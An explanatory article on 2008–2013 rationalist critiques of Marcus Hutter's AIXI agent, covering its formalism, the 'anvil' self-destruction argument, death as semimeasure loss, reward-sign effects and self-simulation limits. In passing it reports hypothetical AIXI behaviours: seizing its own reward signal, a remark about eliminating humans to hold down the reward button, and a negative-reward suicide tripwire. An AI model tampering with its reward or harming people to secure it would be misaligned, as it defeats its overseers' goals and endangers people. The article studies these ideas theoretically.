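# Early rationalist-community objections to AIXI, 2008 to 2013

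## What AIXI is and who criticized it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an artificial agent that learns about an unknown environment by acting in it and picks its actions to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in March 2000 as a formal account of what ideal intelligence would do. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi, Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs about the world. No computer can run AIXI, because it requires unlimited computation.

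Between 2008 and 2013, a loose group of writers argued that AIXI had flaws that more computing power would not fix. Most wrote on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong or worked at a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. The best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the institute. They argued that AIXI would neglect the hardware it ran on, could not recognize itself in the world, and would seize control of its own reward signal. Some wanted to replace it with an agent that learns what to value. Each objection depends on some detail of Hutter's definition.

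### Cycles, rewards and the Solomonoff prior

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. The cycles continue until a last cycle m, the horizon. The part of the input that carries the reward is called the reward channel. Rewards can be rare, as in the chess example in Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), where the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's only goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

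If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, it could search through every possible course of action and choose the best. The hard part is deciding what to believe about an unfamiliar environment. Hutter addressed this with an ideal method for predicting sequences of symbols, which Ray Solomonoff had worked out in the 1960s.

Solomonoff's idea starts with a universal computer, which can run any program, and feeds it coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of n bits is 2 to the power of minus n. That number is the program's weight, and the weights together form the Solomonoff prior. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start with much more weight than complex ones, but every computable explanation starts with some. Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol in a sequence by adding up the weights of all programs whose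 output begins with the data so far, then finding what share of that total goes to each possible next symbol.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2007) sets out a guarantee for Solomonoff's method. Suppose a computable process generates the data, and the shortest program for that process is K bits long. Then the expected squared errors of the method's predictions add up to at most about 0.35 times K, plus a constant, over an infinite sequence. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 350 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs. Because the total is finite, the expected squared errors must shrink toward zero.

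Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, so the probabilities for the next symbol add up to slightly less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semimeasure. Hutter considered the shortfall acceptable and correctable.

### The equation

AIXI carries this method over from passive prediction to action. Its hypotheses are environment programs: programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. With the last sum set apart under the name W, it comes to this:

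```
aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = Σ 2^(−length(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ
```

The parentheses after each "max" or Σ name what it ranges over. The easiest way to read the formula is from the inside out.

U is the universal computer, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what it prints when it runs program q on the actions a₁ to aₘ. W is the total weight of the programs that print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to those actions. The percepts from past cycles are already fixed, so a program that got any of them wrong adds nothing to W, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

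The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the horizon. Multiplying it by W and summing over possible percepts gives an average weighted toward likelier futures. AIXI can skip the usual division by the total weight because it would not change which action is best. Each "max" picks the best action for one cycle. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see the percept of cycle k before it chooses in cycle k+1, and a good plan uses that information. The "arg max" means that the agent outputs the best action itself, whereas a plain "max" would give the value of that action.

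Once someone fixes the computer U, the possible actions and percepts, the horizon m, and a rule for breaking ties, the formula determines every action AIXI takes. It doesn't have to treat chance separately, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

### Two levers

As a simple example of the formula, suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and there are only two environment programs, one 3 bits long and the other 5. The programs give the same output for the left lever but different outputs for the right one.

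| Program | Weight | Reward for Left | Reward for Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 4 |

In units of 1/32, the 3-bit program has weight 4 and the 5-bit program has weight 1. If only one cycle remains, Left is worth 4×1 + 1×1 = 5 and Right is worth 4×0 + 1×4 = 4, so AIXI pulls Left.

With two cycles remaining, AIXI pulls Right instead, although the odds are four to one that the first pull will give no reward. Pulling Left first teaches the agent nothing, because both programs predict a reward of 1. Its best second pull is then Left again, for a total of 10. Pulling Right first rules out one of the programs. If the reward is 0, only the 3-bit program fits, and the agent switches to Left and gets 1, which contributes 4×(0+1) = 4. If the reward is 4, only the 5-bit program fits, and the agent pulls Right again, which contributes 1×(4+4) = 8. The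 total for pulling Right first is therefore 12, compared with 10 for Left.

The agent explores because maxima and sums alternate, so it needs no separate exploration rule. An agent that had to commit to both pulls in advance could get at most 10, by choosing Left-Left.

The real AIXI runs the same calculation over infinitely many programs. Both programs in the example take the lever pulls as given, which is what matters most for AIXI's critics. Each turns pulls into rewards but has no instructions for working out which lever the agent will pull. The same is true of every program in AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of all environment programs to which it gives some probability. Even if a program simulates an entire physical world, including the wiring of a computer that looks exactly like the agent's own, the actions still come from outside the simulation. The formula also takes a maximum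 over both levers in every cycle up to m, whatever happened in earlier cycles.

### The Cartesian boundary

From the start, Hutter modeled the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Two tapes connect them, one carrying the agent's actions to the environment and the other carrying percepts back to the agent. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other machine cannot read or write on.

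The critics called this arrangement Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and percepts. This assumption is harmless for many purposes. A chess program, for example, can treat the board as its whole environment, because no legal move damages the computer it runs on. But the assumption can cause harm in a robot, whose private work tape would be a memory chip that water could damage.

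AIXI is a piece of mathematics and has no chips, but Hutter also defined a variant, AIXItl, that a large enough computer could run. AIXItl considers only programs of length at most l that run for at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, whereas the programs q in AIXI are candidate environments. Each candidate agent outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn.

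A bad candidate could win by giving itself too high a rating. Before the first cycle, therefore, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the candidates for which it finds a proof that they never rate themselves above their expected reward under AIXI's own weighting of environments. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the remaining candidates and takes the action of the one with the highest rating. A candidate that fails to answer within t steps gets a rating of zero for that cycle.

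Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any candidate that is within the limits and can justify its claims in this way, as measured by the reward an agent can provably claim. Its running time is about t times 2^l per cycle, after an even longer initial stage of checking proofs. AIXItl is therefore vastly slower than any program it considers, which matters when it plays against a copy of itself, as in a challenge Yudkowsky posed in 2003.

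AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI, but it keeps the same boundary between agent and environment. It scores candidate policies against the same environment programs, which still receive their actions from outside. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue that presents its author's and Yudkowsky's view against a fictional defender of AIXI, argues that a running AIXItl would be a physical object, which its surroundings could alter in ways that never pass through its input. The dialogue therefore objects to Solomonoff's method mainly because it is Cartesian, meaning that it separates the reasoner from the world, and only secondarily because it is uncomputable.

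### What "optimal" meant

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much reward as AIXI in every environment and strictly more in at least one. He also showed that no agent, including AIXI, can in general match the long-run average reward of an agent that knows its environment from the start. He worded his main claim as an expectation: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." In these debates AIXI was often called provably optimal, which is easy to mistake for a stronger result than the one he had proved.

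*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even pulling the left lever forever, which makes the property nearly meaningless. The paper also showed that AIXI's measured intelligence depends heavily on the choice of U. The standard measure built from Hutter's theory averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, and AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal computer from AIXI's own. The critics of 2008 to 2013 wrote before these results and asked instead what Hutter's setup leaves out.

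AIXI was worth attacking because it was the one fully specified general agent. Hutter had an equation, so critics could work out what it implied, whereas others had what he called a "framework with some gaps to be filled in later". On the LessWrong wiki page *AIXI*, Yudkowsky and Muhia compare the agent to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics exercise, which is unrealistic but which a student has to be able to picture before trying anything harder.

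### Mailing lists, blogs and an institute

The critics' own institutions are almost exactly as old as AIXI. Hutter's first report on it dates from March 2000. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the first message on the mailing list SL4 went out on February 6 of that year, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July. (LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the founding of the list "around 2001", but that is too late: the archive holds a message that Greg A (2000) sent on April 2, 2000.)

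SL4 stood for "Shock Level 4", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling kinds of future technology. One early member, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes the SL4 list as an offshoot of an older one, Extropians, and remembers the safety of artificial general intelligence as its main topic. A separate AGI list served people who wanted to build such systems, and AIXI came up there often enough that Hutter kept a page of extracts on his website, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One poster finds the theory more exciting on paper than in practice, since AIXItl amounts to trying every program of a given length. Yudkowsky issued his 2003 challenge on the AGI list, and Shane Legg, who had proofread Hutter's long exposition of AIXI, was among those who answered.

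The two lists overlapped. Hibbard (2006), for example, sent the same message to SL4, the AGI list and two transhumanist lists when he argued with Yudkowsky over whether reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) has a general safety problem.

The discussion then moved to blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky became its main contributors. Yudkowsky's posts there supplied the first material for LessWrong, a community site with voting and threaded comments. A test version went up in late February 2009, and ordinary members could post from March 5.

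The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on January 30, 2013. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the two organizations agreed that their names were too easy to confuse. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) added that the new name suited its shift toward technical research. By 2014, its research agenda included several of the complaints about AIXI.

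### A scattered record

People made much of the criticism in comment threads, talks and passing remarks rather than in articles, assuming that somebody had written out the full argument elsewhere. In 2011 a LessWrong reader wanted to link to the critique of AIXI that Yudkowsky had planned to write, could not find it, and asked whether it existed. Another reader suggested the 2003 exchange on the AGI list. The first reader took this as confirmation that Yudkowsky had never posted the critique on LessWrong.

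Some attributions were also wrong. A participant in the same conversation remembered a talk in which the speaker said that AIXI would get rid of all the humans and put a brick on the reward button. The speaker turned out to be Roko, another LessWrong user, not Yudkowsky. Old messages were also hard to check. That same spring, commenters discussing whether to close SL4 for good complained that the writings of Wei Dai, a frequent contributor, were spread over five forums.

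Many participants also knew AIXI only at second hand. One commenter admitted to having tried Hutter's introduction a couple of times without getting very far, and relied on a one-paragraph summary that said AIXI searches all algorithms up to a given length and tries each one to find the best. That summary describes AIXItl fairly well but is wrong about AIXI. So when a commenter claimed that "AIXI" could not do something, it is sometimes unclear which of the two they meant, and the difference can decide whether the objection works. Commenters who made an argument in a few sentences also seldom stated their premises, so any step-by-step version of it is partly guesswork about what they would have accepted.

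Some readers thought the critics should have made a stronger case, since AIXI is precisely defined. One complained that Yudkowsky had had nine years to prove mathematically that AIXI would do something evil. Another replied that such a proof would need a formal statement of what people want, which nobody has. That reply is sound for the charge that AIXI would harm people, but not for the charge that it would wreck its own hardware, since an agent that does so fails by its own standard, the sum of its rewards. Proving the second charge doesn't require a theory of what people want, but it does require a formal model of an agent whose hardware is part of its environment. Hutter's model doesn't provide this, because it treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines with private tapes.

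## The anvil argument: why AIXI might not protect its hardware

In 2008, a commenter on Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias post "Qualitatively Confused" remarked that with enough computing time, people could build a working AI out of AIXItl. Yudkowsky replied that people kept saying this and that it wasn't true, and he gave three brief reasons. The first, which LessWrong readers came to call the anvil problem, was that AIXI would risk destroying its own hardware because it considers no hypothesis in which the world can change its computation.

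Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity, to test a hypothesis that doing so brings reward. They could not conceive of an outside event changing how they compute. For the same reason, he thought, AIXI could not understand drugs, let alone suicide. He added that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent will always get a chance to win back what it loses.

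His other two reasons concerned AIXItl. First, it is far slower than any program it considers. Second, a world with a computer large enough to run AIXItl would have room for other programs of similar size, which AIXItl could not model. Many years later Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who has also written about AIXI with Hutter, answered the comment point by point and called this second claim very likely false for at least some approximations of AIXI. An approximation can treat whatever it cannot compute as chance. If an agent keeps only the N simplest environment programs, it puts more and more weight on the one that predicts best as data come in, even if that program treats a rival computer's behavior as partly random. Wyeth granted that such a world would contain many things that are hard to predict, perhaps including other approximations of AIXI, so no single approximation would necessarily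 take over quickly, but an agent can work without predicting everything.

Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that AIXItl contains a "magical part", the theorem prover that checks that candidate agents never overestimate their own performance. Wyeth accepted this description of the theorem prover but did not consider it magical. AIXItl outperforms only algorithms that have a proof of good performance, and as far as Wyeth could remember, AIXItl has no such proof. Neither complaint applies to the uncomputable AIXI, which has no theorem prover and has unlimited computing time, whereas the anvil argument is meant for both agents.

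The remark about winning losses back is true of Hutter's optimality theorems but not of his definition of the agent. One reader asked whether it meant that AIXI could not learn Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a crate pushed into a corner can make the level unsolvable. AIXI can learn it, at least in principle. The rules of Sokoban are computable, so one of AIXI's programs models them, and once that program has enough weight, AIXI will plan around the corners. But AIXI isn't guaranteed to solve the level, because it may push a crate into a corner before it has learned the rules. Another commenter made the same point about AIXItl, saying that people can run it in a world with permanent losses but that the optimality results then no longer apply. A crushed processor is a permanent loss, so those results don't rule out AIXI letting an anvil destroy its hardware.

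### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's sentence about the anvil compresses a longer argument. With the missing steps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. AIXI predicts the future only with environment programs, which take its actions as input and return percepts.
2. When AIXI rates an action, it assumes that it will choose the best available action in every later cycle up to the horizon.
3. So none of its hypotheses describes an event that changes or stops its own computation.
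4. A machine running AIXI would be a physical object, and a falling anvil could stop its computation.
5. So AIXI leaves the real cost of dropping the anvil out of its calculation.
6. Some environment programs predict extra reward for dropping the anvil, and each of them has some weight.
7. At some point, the gain that AIXI expects from those programs will exceed the loss it expects from all the others.
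8. So AIXI will at some point drop the anvil.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. The comparison also shows a gap between steps 3 and 5. A player who never imagines that the game could damage his brain can still learn that walking into lava ends the game. Similarly, AIXI can learn to avoid an anvil without understanding what it does to a processor, as long as it expects little reward afterward.

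Step 7 is also doubtful. AIXI experiments only when its own calculation favors the experiment, as with the two levers. An AIXI specialist whose anonymous comments appeared on LessWrong noted that it explores no more than is strictly rational. For every program in which the anvil brings a treat, there is a similar one in which it brings a disaster. Getting from "might" to "will" would require comparing the weights of these programs, which Yudkowsky's comment doesn't do.

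Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published a more careful version in 2012, in the chapter *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*. They wrote that AIXI does not model itself to predict its future actions. Its definition assumes that it will keep choosing reward-maximizing actions until the horizon, even when something has predictably destroyed the machine by then. They credited the point to a personal communication from Daniel Dewey on August 22, 2011. They cover steps 1 to 5 and conclude that AIXI's picture is inaccurate for real machines, which can malfunction or modify themselves, but this does not imply that AIXI would seek out an anvil.

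### Physics with an exception

In an exchange with another LessWrong user, Tim Freeman, Wei Dai worked out in more detail what AIXI would believe about its own body. Their comments appear under Yudkowsky's post "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality", which dates from January 31, 2008, according to a later discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The exchange must have taken place after Dai proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009, because he urges Freeman to study it.

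Freeman thought it was "just wrong" to claim that AIXI would lack a proper understanding of its body. He counted Yudkowsky, Dai and the commenter Tim Tyler among those who had made this mistake.

In reply, Dai supposed that AIXI exists in a universe computed by a short program P. AIXI's hypotheses have to accept its actions and return its percepts, but P alone has no input for the actions. Dai suggested that the simplest hypothesis that fits is P plus extra code. This code overrides the laws of physics at the machine's output ports (say, the wires to its motors) to write AIXI's actions there, and reads the percepts off the input ports.

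Suppose AIXI considers an action that would destroy its processor. In the real universe, the motor wires would then stop carrying signals, but in Dai's program the extra code would keep writing actions onto them, because it never got those actions from the processor. AIXI would therefore expect to keep controlling its body after its processor was destroyed.

Dai added that this works only as long as the ports survive. An anvil that flattened the whole robot would also crush its camera and reward receiver, and Dai's program, which contains the correct physics, would predict that. If the code that reads the ports returns zero for a smashed receiver, AIXI has a strong reason to stay out from under the anvil. The dangerous case is damage that ruins the processor but spares the ports. In the same thread, Tyler gave the example of a robot that digs into its own brain with its mining claws. He found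 this quite plausible, and suggested that AIXI might even find it rewarding to rip out its own inhibition circuits.

A comment under *The Problem with AIXI* reports a defense with the same limit. According to this defense, AIXI would model its hardware by watching itself act through its camera, just as an agent writing on paper can see its own hand holding the pen. The commenter excludes only "perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits", which is the processor.

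Freeman replied to Dai that an exception to physics takes extra bits to describe. If an AIXI had seen enough machines like itself, or enough of its own inner workings, its simplest hypothesis would be that its outputs came from ordinary physics. A program that can compute those outputs needs no code to inject them, and even predicting them partially would shorten the description. Such an AIXI would expect its outputs to have no further effect once it had destroyed itself.

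Dai answered that a program with no injection code gives every action equal value and so plays no role in AIXI's decisions. He was right. Suppose the plain-physics program has 99.9% of the weight and Dai's program has the other 0.1%. The plain-physics program works out for itself what the machine will do, whichever action AIXI happens to be evaluating. It therefore predicts the same rewards for dropping the anvil as for leaving it alone, and it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. The 0.1% makes the decision. (What happens if programs that ignore the agent's actions take over completely is the subject of the existential despair argument.)

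Dai went too far in saying that AIXI would exclude any program without the injection code. Hutter's formula keeps every program that reproduces the percepts, whether or not it reads the actions. Freeman's argument still fails, because the remaining programs cancel out.

A different program would give AIXI a reason to protect its processor. Suppose the extra code writes AIXI's actions into the processor, and ordinary physics carries the signal from there to the motors. This program responds to AIXI's actions and predicts that they will stop having any effect once the processor breaks. Like Dai's program, it contains an exception to physics, but in a different place. While the processor is intact, the two programs predict exactly the same percepts, so AIXI can't learn from normal operation which is right. Their relative weight stays where the Solomonoff prior set it, which depends on how many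 bits each program needs to specify the location of its exception. (Their predictions could differ after minor damage, which is how AIXI might learn from experience to protect itself.) Neither Dai nor Freeman estimated those lengths. Freeman called the back-and-forth useless and proposed turning it into a programming problem with some experiments in Python, and Dai agreed.

### The anvil as a gamble

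A small example shows how much depends on such weights. Suppose AIXI has 10 cycles left and normally gets a reward of 0.5 per cycle. It has two hypotheses about what happens if it drops an anvil on itself now.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Total reward if AIXI drops it | Total reward if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The anvil changes nothing | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward rises to 1 per cycle | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |

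Dropping the anvil has an expected value of 0.9×5 + 0.1×10 = 5.5, compared with 5 for leaving it alone, so AIXI drops it. Neither hypothesis it considers predicts any harm from doing so.

A third hypothesis is that the anvil is fatal and AIXI receives no further reward. If this hypothesis has probability p and the other two share the rest in the same 9 to 1 ratio, dropping the anvil is worth 5.5×(1−p), while leaving it alone is still worth 5. AIXI therefore leaves the anvil alone once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

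At exactly 1/11, the fatal hypothesis has the same weight as the hypothesis on which reward doubles, because AIXI would lose 5 under the first and gain 5 under the second. If each hypothesis is a single program, the outcome depends on which program is shorter.

The higher AIXI's normal reward, the less reason it has to risk the anvil. At a normal reward of 0.9 per cycle, the anvil can add only 1 to the total but can reduce it by 9, so the fatal program needs just one ninth of the other program's weight to deter AIXI. At a normal reward of 0.1, it needs nine times the other program's weight.

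### Can AIXI expect to die?

If steps 3 and 5 of the argument are right, AIXI can't have a fatal hypothesis at all, and p is always zero.

But AIXI's hypotheses include a program that returns a black image and a reward of 0 in every cycle after the anvil falls. This environment is computable, so it has some weight. The anonymous specialist saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving a fixed "black" or "nothing" with a fixed reward, and added that calling one of these scenarios death is somewhat arbitrary. For a reward maximizer, this seems right. The black-image program is a false description, since a crushed machine receives no images, but it gives the correct value to dropping the anvil.

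AIXI can also represent its own death more literally, through the programs that stop producing output and leave its probabilities for the next percept summing to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed interpreting this shortfall, known as semimeasure loss, as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If the probabilities of the possible percepts after some action sum to 0.97, the agent assigns a 3% probability to dying at that step. This interpretation fits the formalism well because an agent in Hutter's setup is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input, and the agent never acts again.

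Martin and colleagues then proved that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. The proof takes any environment with semimeasure loss and adds a death percept, which gets the missing probability, has a reward of 0, and repeats forever once it appears. The probabilities now sum to 1, and every policy has the same value as before because the added futures contribute only zeros to the expected reward. An agent can therefore take death into account without representing it explicitly.

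This undermines the inference from step 3 to step 5. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation stops, but it has many in which its percepts or rewards stop, and these can deter it just as well.

As a fallback, critics on LessWrong argued that the shortest program that fits the data so far will contain no instruction to stop, because such an instruction requires extra bits and AIXI has never experienced a stop that could rule out the simpler programs. They concluded that AIXI would never assign death a high probability, even if the hypothesis were available to it. This is a good reason to expect "the anvil changes nothing" to outweigh "the anvil is fatal". But any special clause about anvils adds bits, including a clause that promises a reward. In the example above, death only had to be about as likely as the treat, not the most likely outcome.

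### The sign of the rewards

If death is read as a reward of 0, adding the same constant to every other reward can change what AIXI chooses. Adding a constant normally makes no difference to a reward maximizer, because it raises or lowers all the options equally. Here, though, the reward assigned to semimeasure loss stays at 0 while the others move.

If the fatal hypothesis in the anvil example has probability 1/2, dropping the anvil is worth 2.75 and leaving it alone is worth 5, so AIXI leaves it alone. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, normal life brings −0.5 per cycle and the treat brings 0. Leaving the anvil alone is then worth −5, and dropping it is worth 0.5×(0.9×(−5) + 0.1×0) + 0.5×0 = −2.25. AIXI therefore drops the anvil, and the value of dropping it rises with the probability AIXI assigns to the fatal hypothesis.

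Martin and colleagues proved the general result for an agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death as long as some available action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Hutter's chess example falls in between because it has both positive and negative rewards, and an agent in a hopeless position would do better to die than to be checkmated.

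The paper suggests that this could serve as a safety device. Designers could give an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it is competent enough to find a way, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. Unlike other tripwires, this one has no explicit condition for a clever agent to get around. The paper describes the proposal as tentative and notes that a suicidal agent would pose its own safety risk.

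Whether AIXI would drop the anvil on itself depends partly on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If all rewards are negative, AIXI might drop the anvil because it understands the danger. Yudkowsky does not mention the reward scale in his argument.

### Survival as misleading evidence

AIXI cannot learn from its own death, so surviving misleads it about how dangerous its environment is. Suppose an environment kills the agent with probability 10% in each cycle. AIXI also considers a hypothesis in which the world is otherwise identical but the agent never dies. Each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the deadly hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9, so after 44 cycles they have fallen by a factor of about 100. Only AIXI's death could shift the odds back toward the deadly hypothesis, and AIXI cannot update after it dies.

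Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's belief in a risky environment can never rise relative to its belief in an otherwise identical safe one. They also proved that its estimate of the probability of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero however large the true risk is. An AIXI that worked every day beneath a swinging anvil would grow steadily more confident that the anvil was harmless.

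The result doesn't extend to actions that AIXI never takes. The paper gives the example of a cliff, where jumping is always fatal and the only other action is always safe. If AIXI never jumps, the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and an otherwise identical one in which it is safe make the same predictions. Survival therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis, and AIXI can go on believing indefinitely that the jump would kill it.

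An anvil that AIXI has never dropped is like the cliff. Whether AIXI drops it depends on the prior and on whatever AIXI can infer from watching anvils fall on other things. If AIXI is suspicious enough at the start to avoid dropping the anvil, surviving without dropping it will not reduce that suspicion. Otherwise, AIXI drops the anvil and is destroyed before it can learn from the mistake.

These theorems assume that the true environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and they define death as the environment failing to return a percept. They don't establish whether AIXI would expect damage to a particular processor to cause death in this sense. To expect this, AIXI would need to give enough weight to a program in which its percepts or its control end when the processor breaks, relative to Dai's program, in which both continue.

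One commenter proposed giving AIXItl a prior on which certain parts of the physical world must survive, or else all future rewards will be zero. Wyeth replied that expressing this mathematically would be far from trivial, because someone would have to specify which parts must survive and what it means to preserve them, and AIXI doesn't assume our laws of physics. Wyeth thought the result would no longer look much like AIXItl.

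### What remains unproved

Wyeth also qualified Yampolskiy and Fox's statement because of semimeasure loss. Wyeth called their description of AIXI pretty accurate, but pointed out that AIXI's beliefs allow for the percepts to end, so technically it doesn't assume that it will always go on acting. This holds for the recent definition of AIXI, which adds up expected rewards one cycle at a time. According to Wyeth, the older definition does assume that the interaction never ends, so the chapter may be outdated rather than mistaken.

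The older definition, the one-line formula given earlier, counts only futures in which the percepts continue to the horizon. A program that stops producing percepts after five cycles therefore adds nothing to an action's score, not even the rewards from those five cycles. But the formula doesn't redistribute that program's weight to the others, so as long as rewards are positive, an action that might end the percepts still scores lower than it otherwise would. AIXI can therefore count death as a loss under either definition.

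Wyeth mainly objected that nobody had made the anvil argument rigorous. We can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that doesn't prove that it would destroy itself. An approximation of AIXI would form many accurate beliefs about its hardware. It might even conclude that the hardware was running an approximation of AIXI that maximized the same reward signal. Wyeth suggested that it might then defend the hardware as an ally.

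Dai's program gives one possible reason why AIXI might not protect its processor. If AIXI believes that its actions reach the motors whatever the processor does, it has no reason to defend the processor as an ally, because the processor contributes nothing that AIXI couldn't supply without it. Wyeth's suggestion works only if AIXI gives enough weight to programs in which the processor makes a difference.

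Wyeth didn't claim that AIXI would be safe. In the comment, Wyeth concedes that AIXI's picture of itself is philosophically wrong, so it is reasonable to expect defective behavior. In another discussion, Wyeth went further and said that the prevailing view, that AIXI would not protect its brain, may well be correct. Wyeth thought the flaw would probably lead AIXI to destroy itself eventually if it became powerful enough to plan around its pain signals.

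The formal work since then has addressed a related problem. Wyeth and Hutter observed that people usually assume, without proof, that the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world fails. They studied that approach in an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's method to predict its own actions along with its percepts. They proved that if an environment returns each action as the next percept, there are some sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never learns this trivial rule. However, an adversary chooses those sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one by itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn deterministic environments, even when an adversary chooses the actions. These theorems concern prediction, and none involves an agent whose processor can break.

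## An agent that is missing from its own hypotheses

Some critics argued that AIXI must be wrong about itself, because it considers only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI. One LessWrong writer concluded that AIXI "can't find itself in the universe", and added that computable versions such as AIXItl usually fail too, because they generally can't simulate themselves.

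A reader asked what "find themselves" meant. The phrase could mean that AIXI cannot simulate itself exactly, that it cannot form even a rough model of itself, or that it cannot represent the fact that some object in the world is AIXI. Forum writers tended not to distinguish these claims, but AIXI's uncomputability directly supports only the first.

### Exact self-simulation

Calculating AIXI's weights requires knowing which programs print the percepts it has seen. Some programs take a very long time to print their next symbol and others never print it, and no general method can tell the two apart. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's action that always settles on the right one. The paper also defined a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within any chosen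 margin of the best possible.

None of AIXI's hypotheses can simulate a working AIXI in every situation, because anyone could run such a program to compute AIXI's actions, and AIXI is incomputable. AIXI can still have a hypothesis that matches everything it has done so far, because a program can list any finite record of actions. Listing 1,000 choices between two levers, for example, takes about 1,000 bits.

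Another commenter pointed out that AIXI can't exist in a computable universe either. If our universe is computable, people could build only approximations of AIXI, and every approximation is a computable program that the ideal AIXI could represent exactly. The critics needed a different argument to show that a buildable machine can't simulate itself.

AIXItl is too slow to be one of the programs it considers, since each cycle takes it about 2^l times as many steps as any of those programs may use. One poster in the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* thought that the exponent could be small enough in practice to make human-level AI feasible. But even if l is only 20 and t is one million, AIXItl needs about 10^12 steps per cycle, while each program it considers may use only 10^6. Raising t to 10^12 would give those programs enough steps to run the old AIXItl, but the new AIXItl would need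 about 10^18.

Because AIXItl is computable, some environment program simulates it, and AIXItl includes this program when it checks whether its candidate programs overestimate their own performance. But the candidates must make the predictions, and none of them can run the simulation within its time limit.

A candidate might still predict AIXItl without repeating all its work. If the same candidate has the highest rating in every cycle, AIXItl behaves exactly like that candidate, and in this example the candidate runs about a million times faster than AIXItl.

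### The clone challenge of 2003

Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge on the AGI list came out of an argument with Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel doubted that anyone needed a systematic theory of AI morality before building such a system. Yudkowsky thought AIXI was an "acid test" of people's intuitions because it was completely defined, so nobody could answer an objection by promising future features.

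Yudkowsky claimed that humans could easily solve some physically realizable problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle. Goertzel replied that he did not see this and did not believe it. Yudkowsky then promised an intuitively fair example that would measure success strictly by reward, so it would not depend on anyone's views about morality.

Shane Legg guessed that the challenge would involve mathematical statements of the kind Kurt Gödel used to show that some truths cannot be proved within a given system. Yudkowsky said it was quite different. He said that AIXItl, if rewarded for judging such statements correctly, would work out how the questioner was marking them, and he expected it to far outperform humans with the same limits on length and time.

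His example was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With typical rewards, a player gets:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

If the copy's move is already fixed, defecting always gives a higher payoff. But two identical players with identical information will make the same move, so they can only get 3 each or 1 each. A person who noticed this might cooperate, even from purely selfish motives. Yudkowsky argued that AIXItl would defect because it could not account for the correlation.

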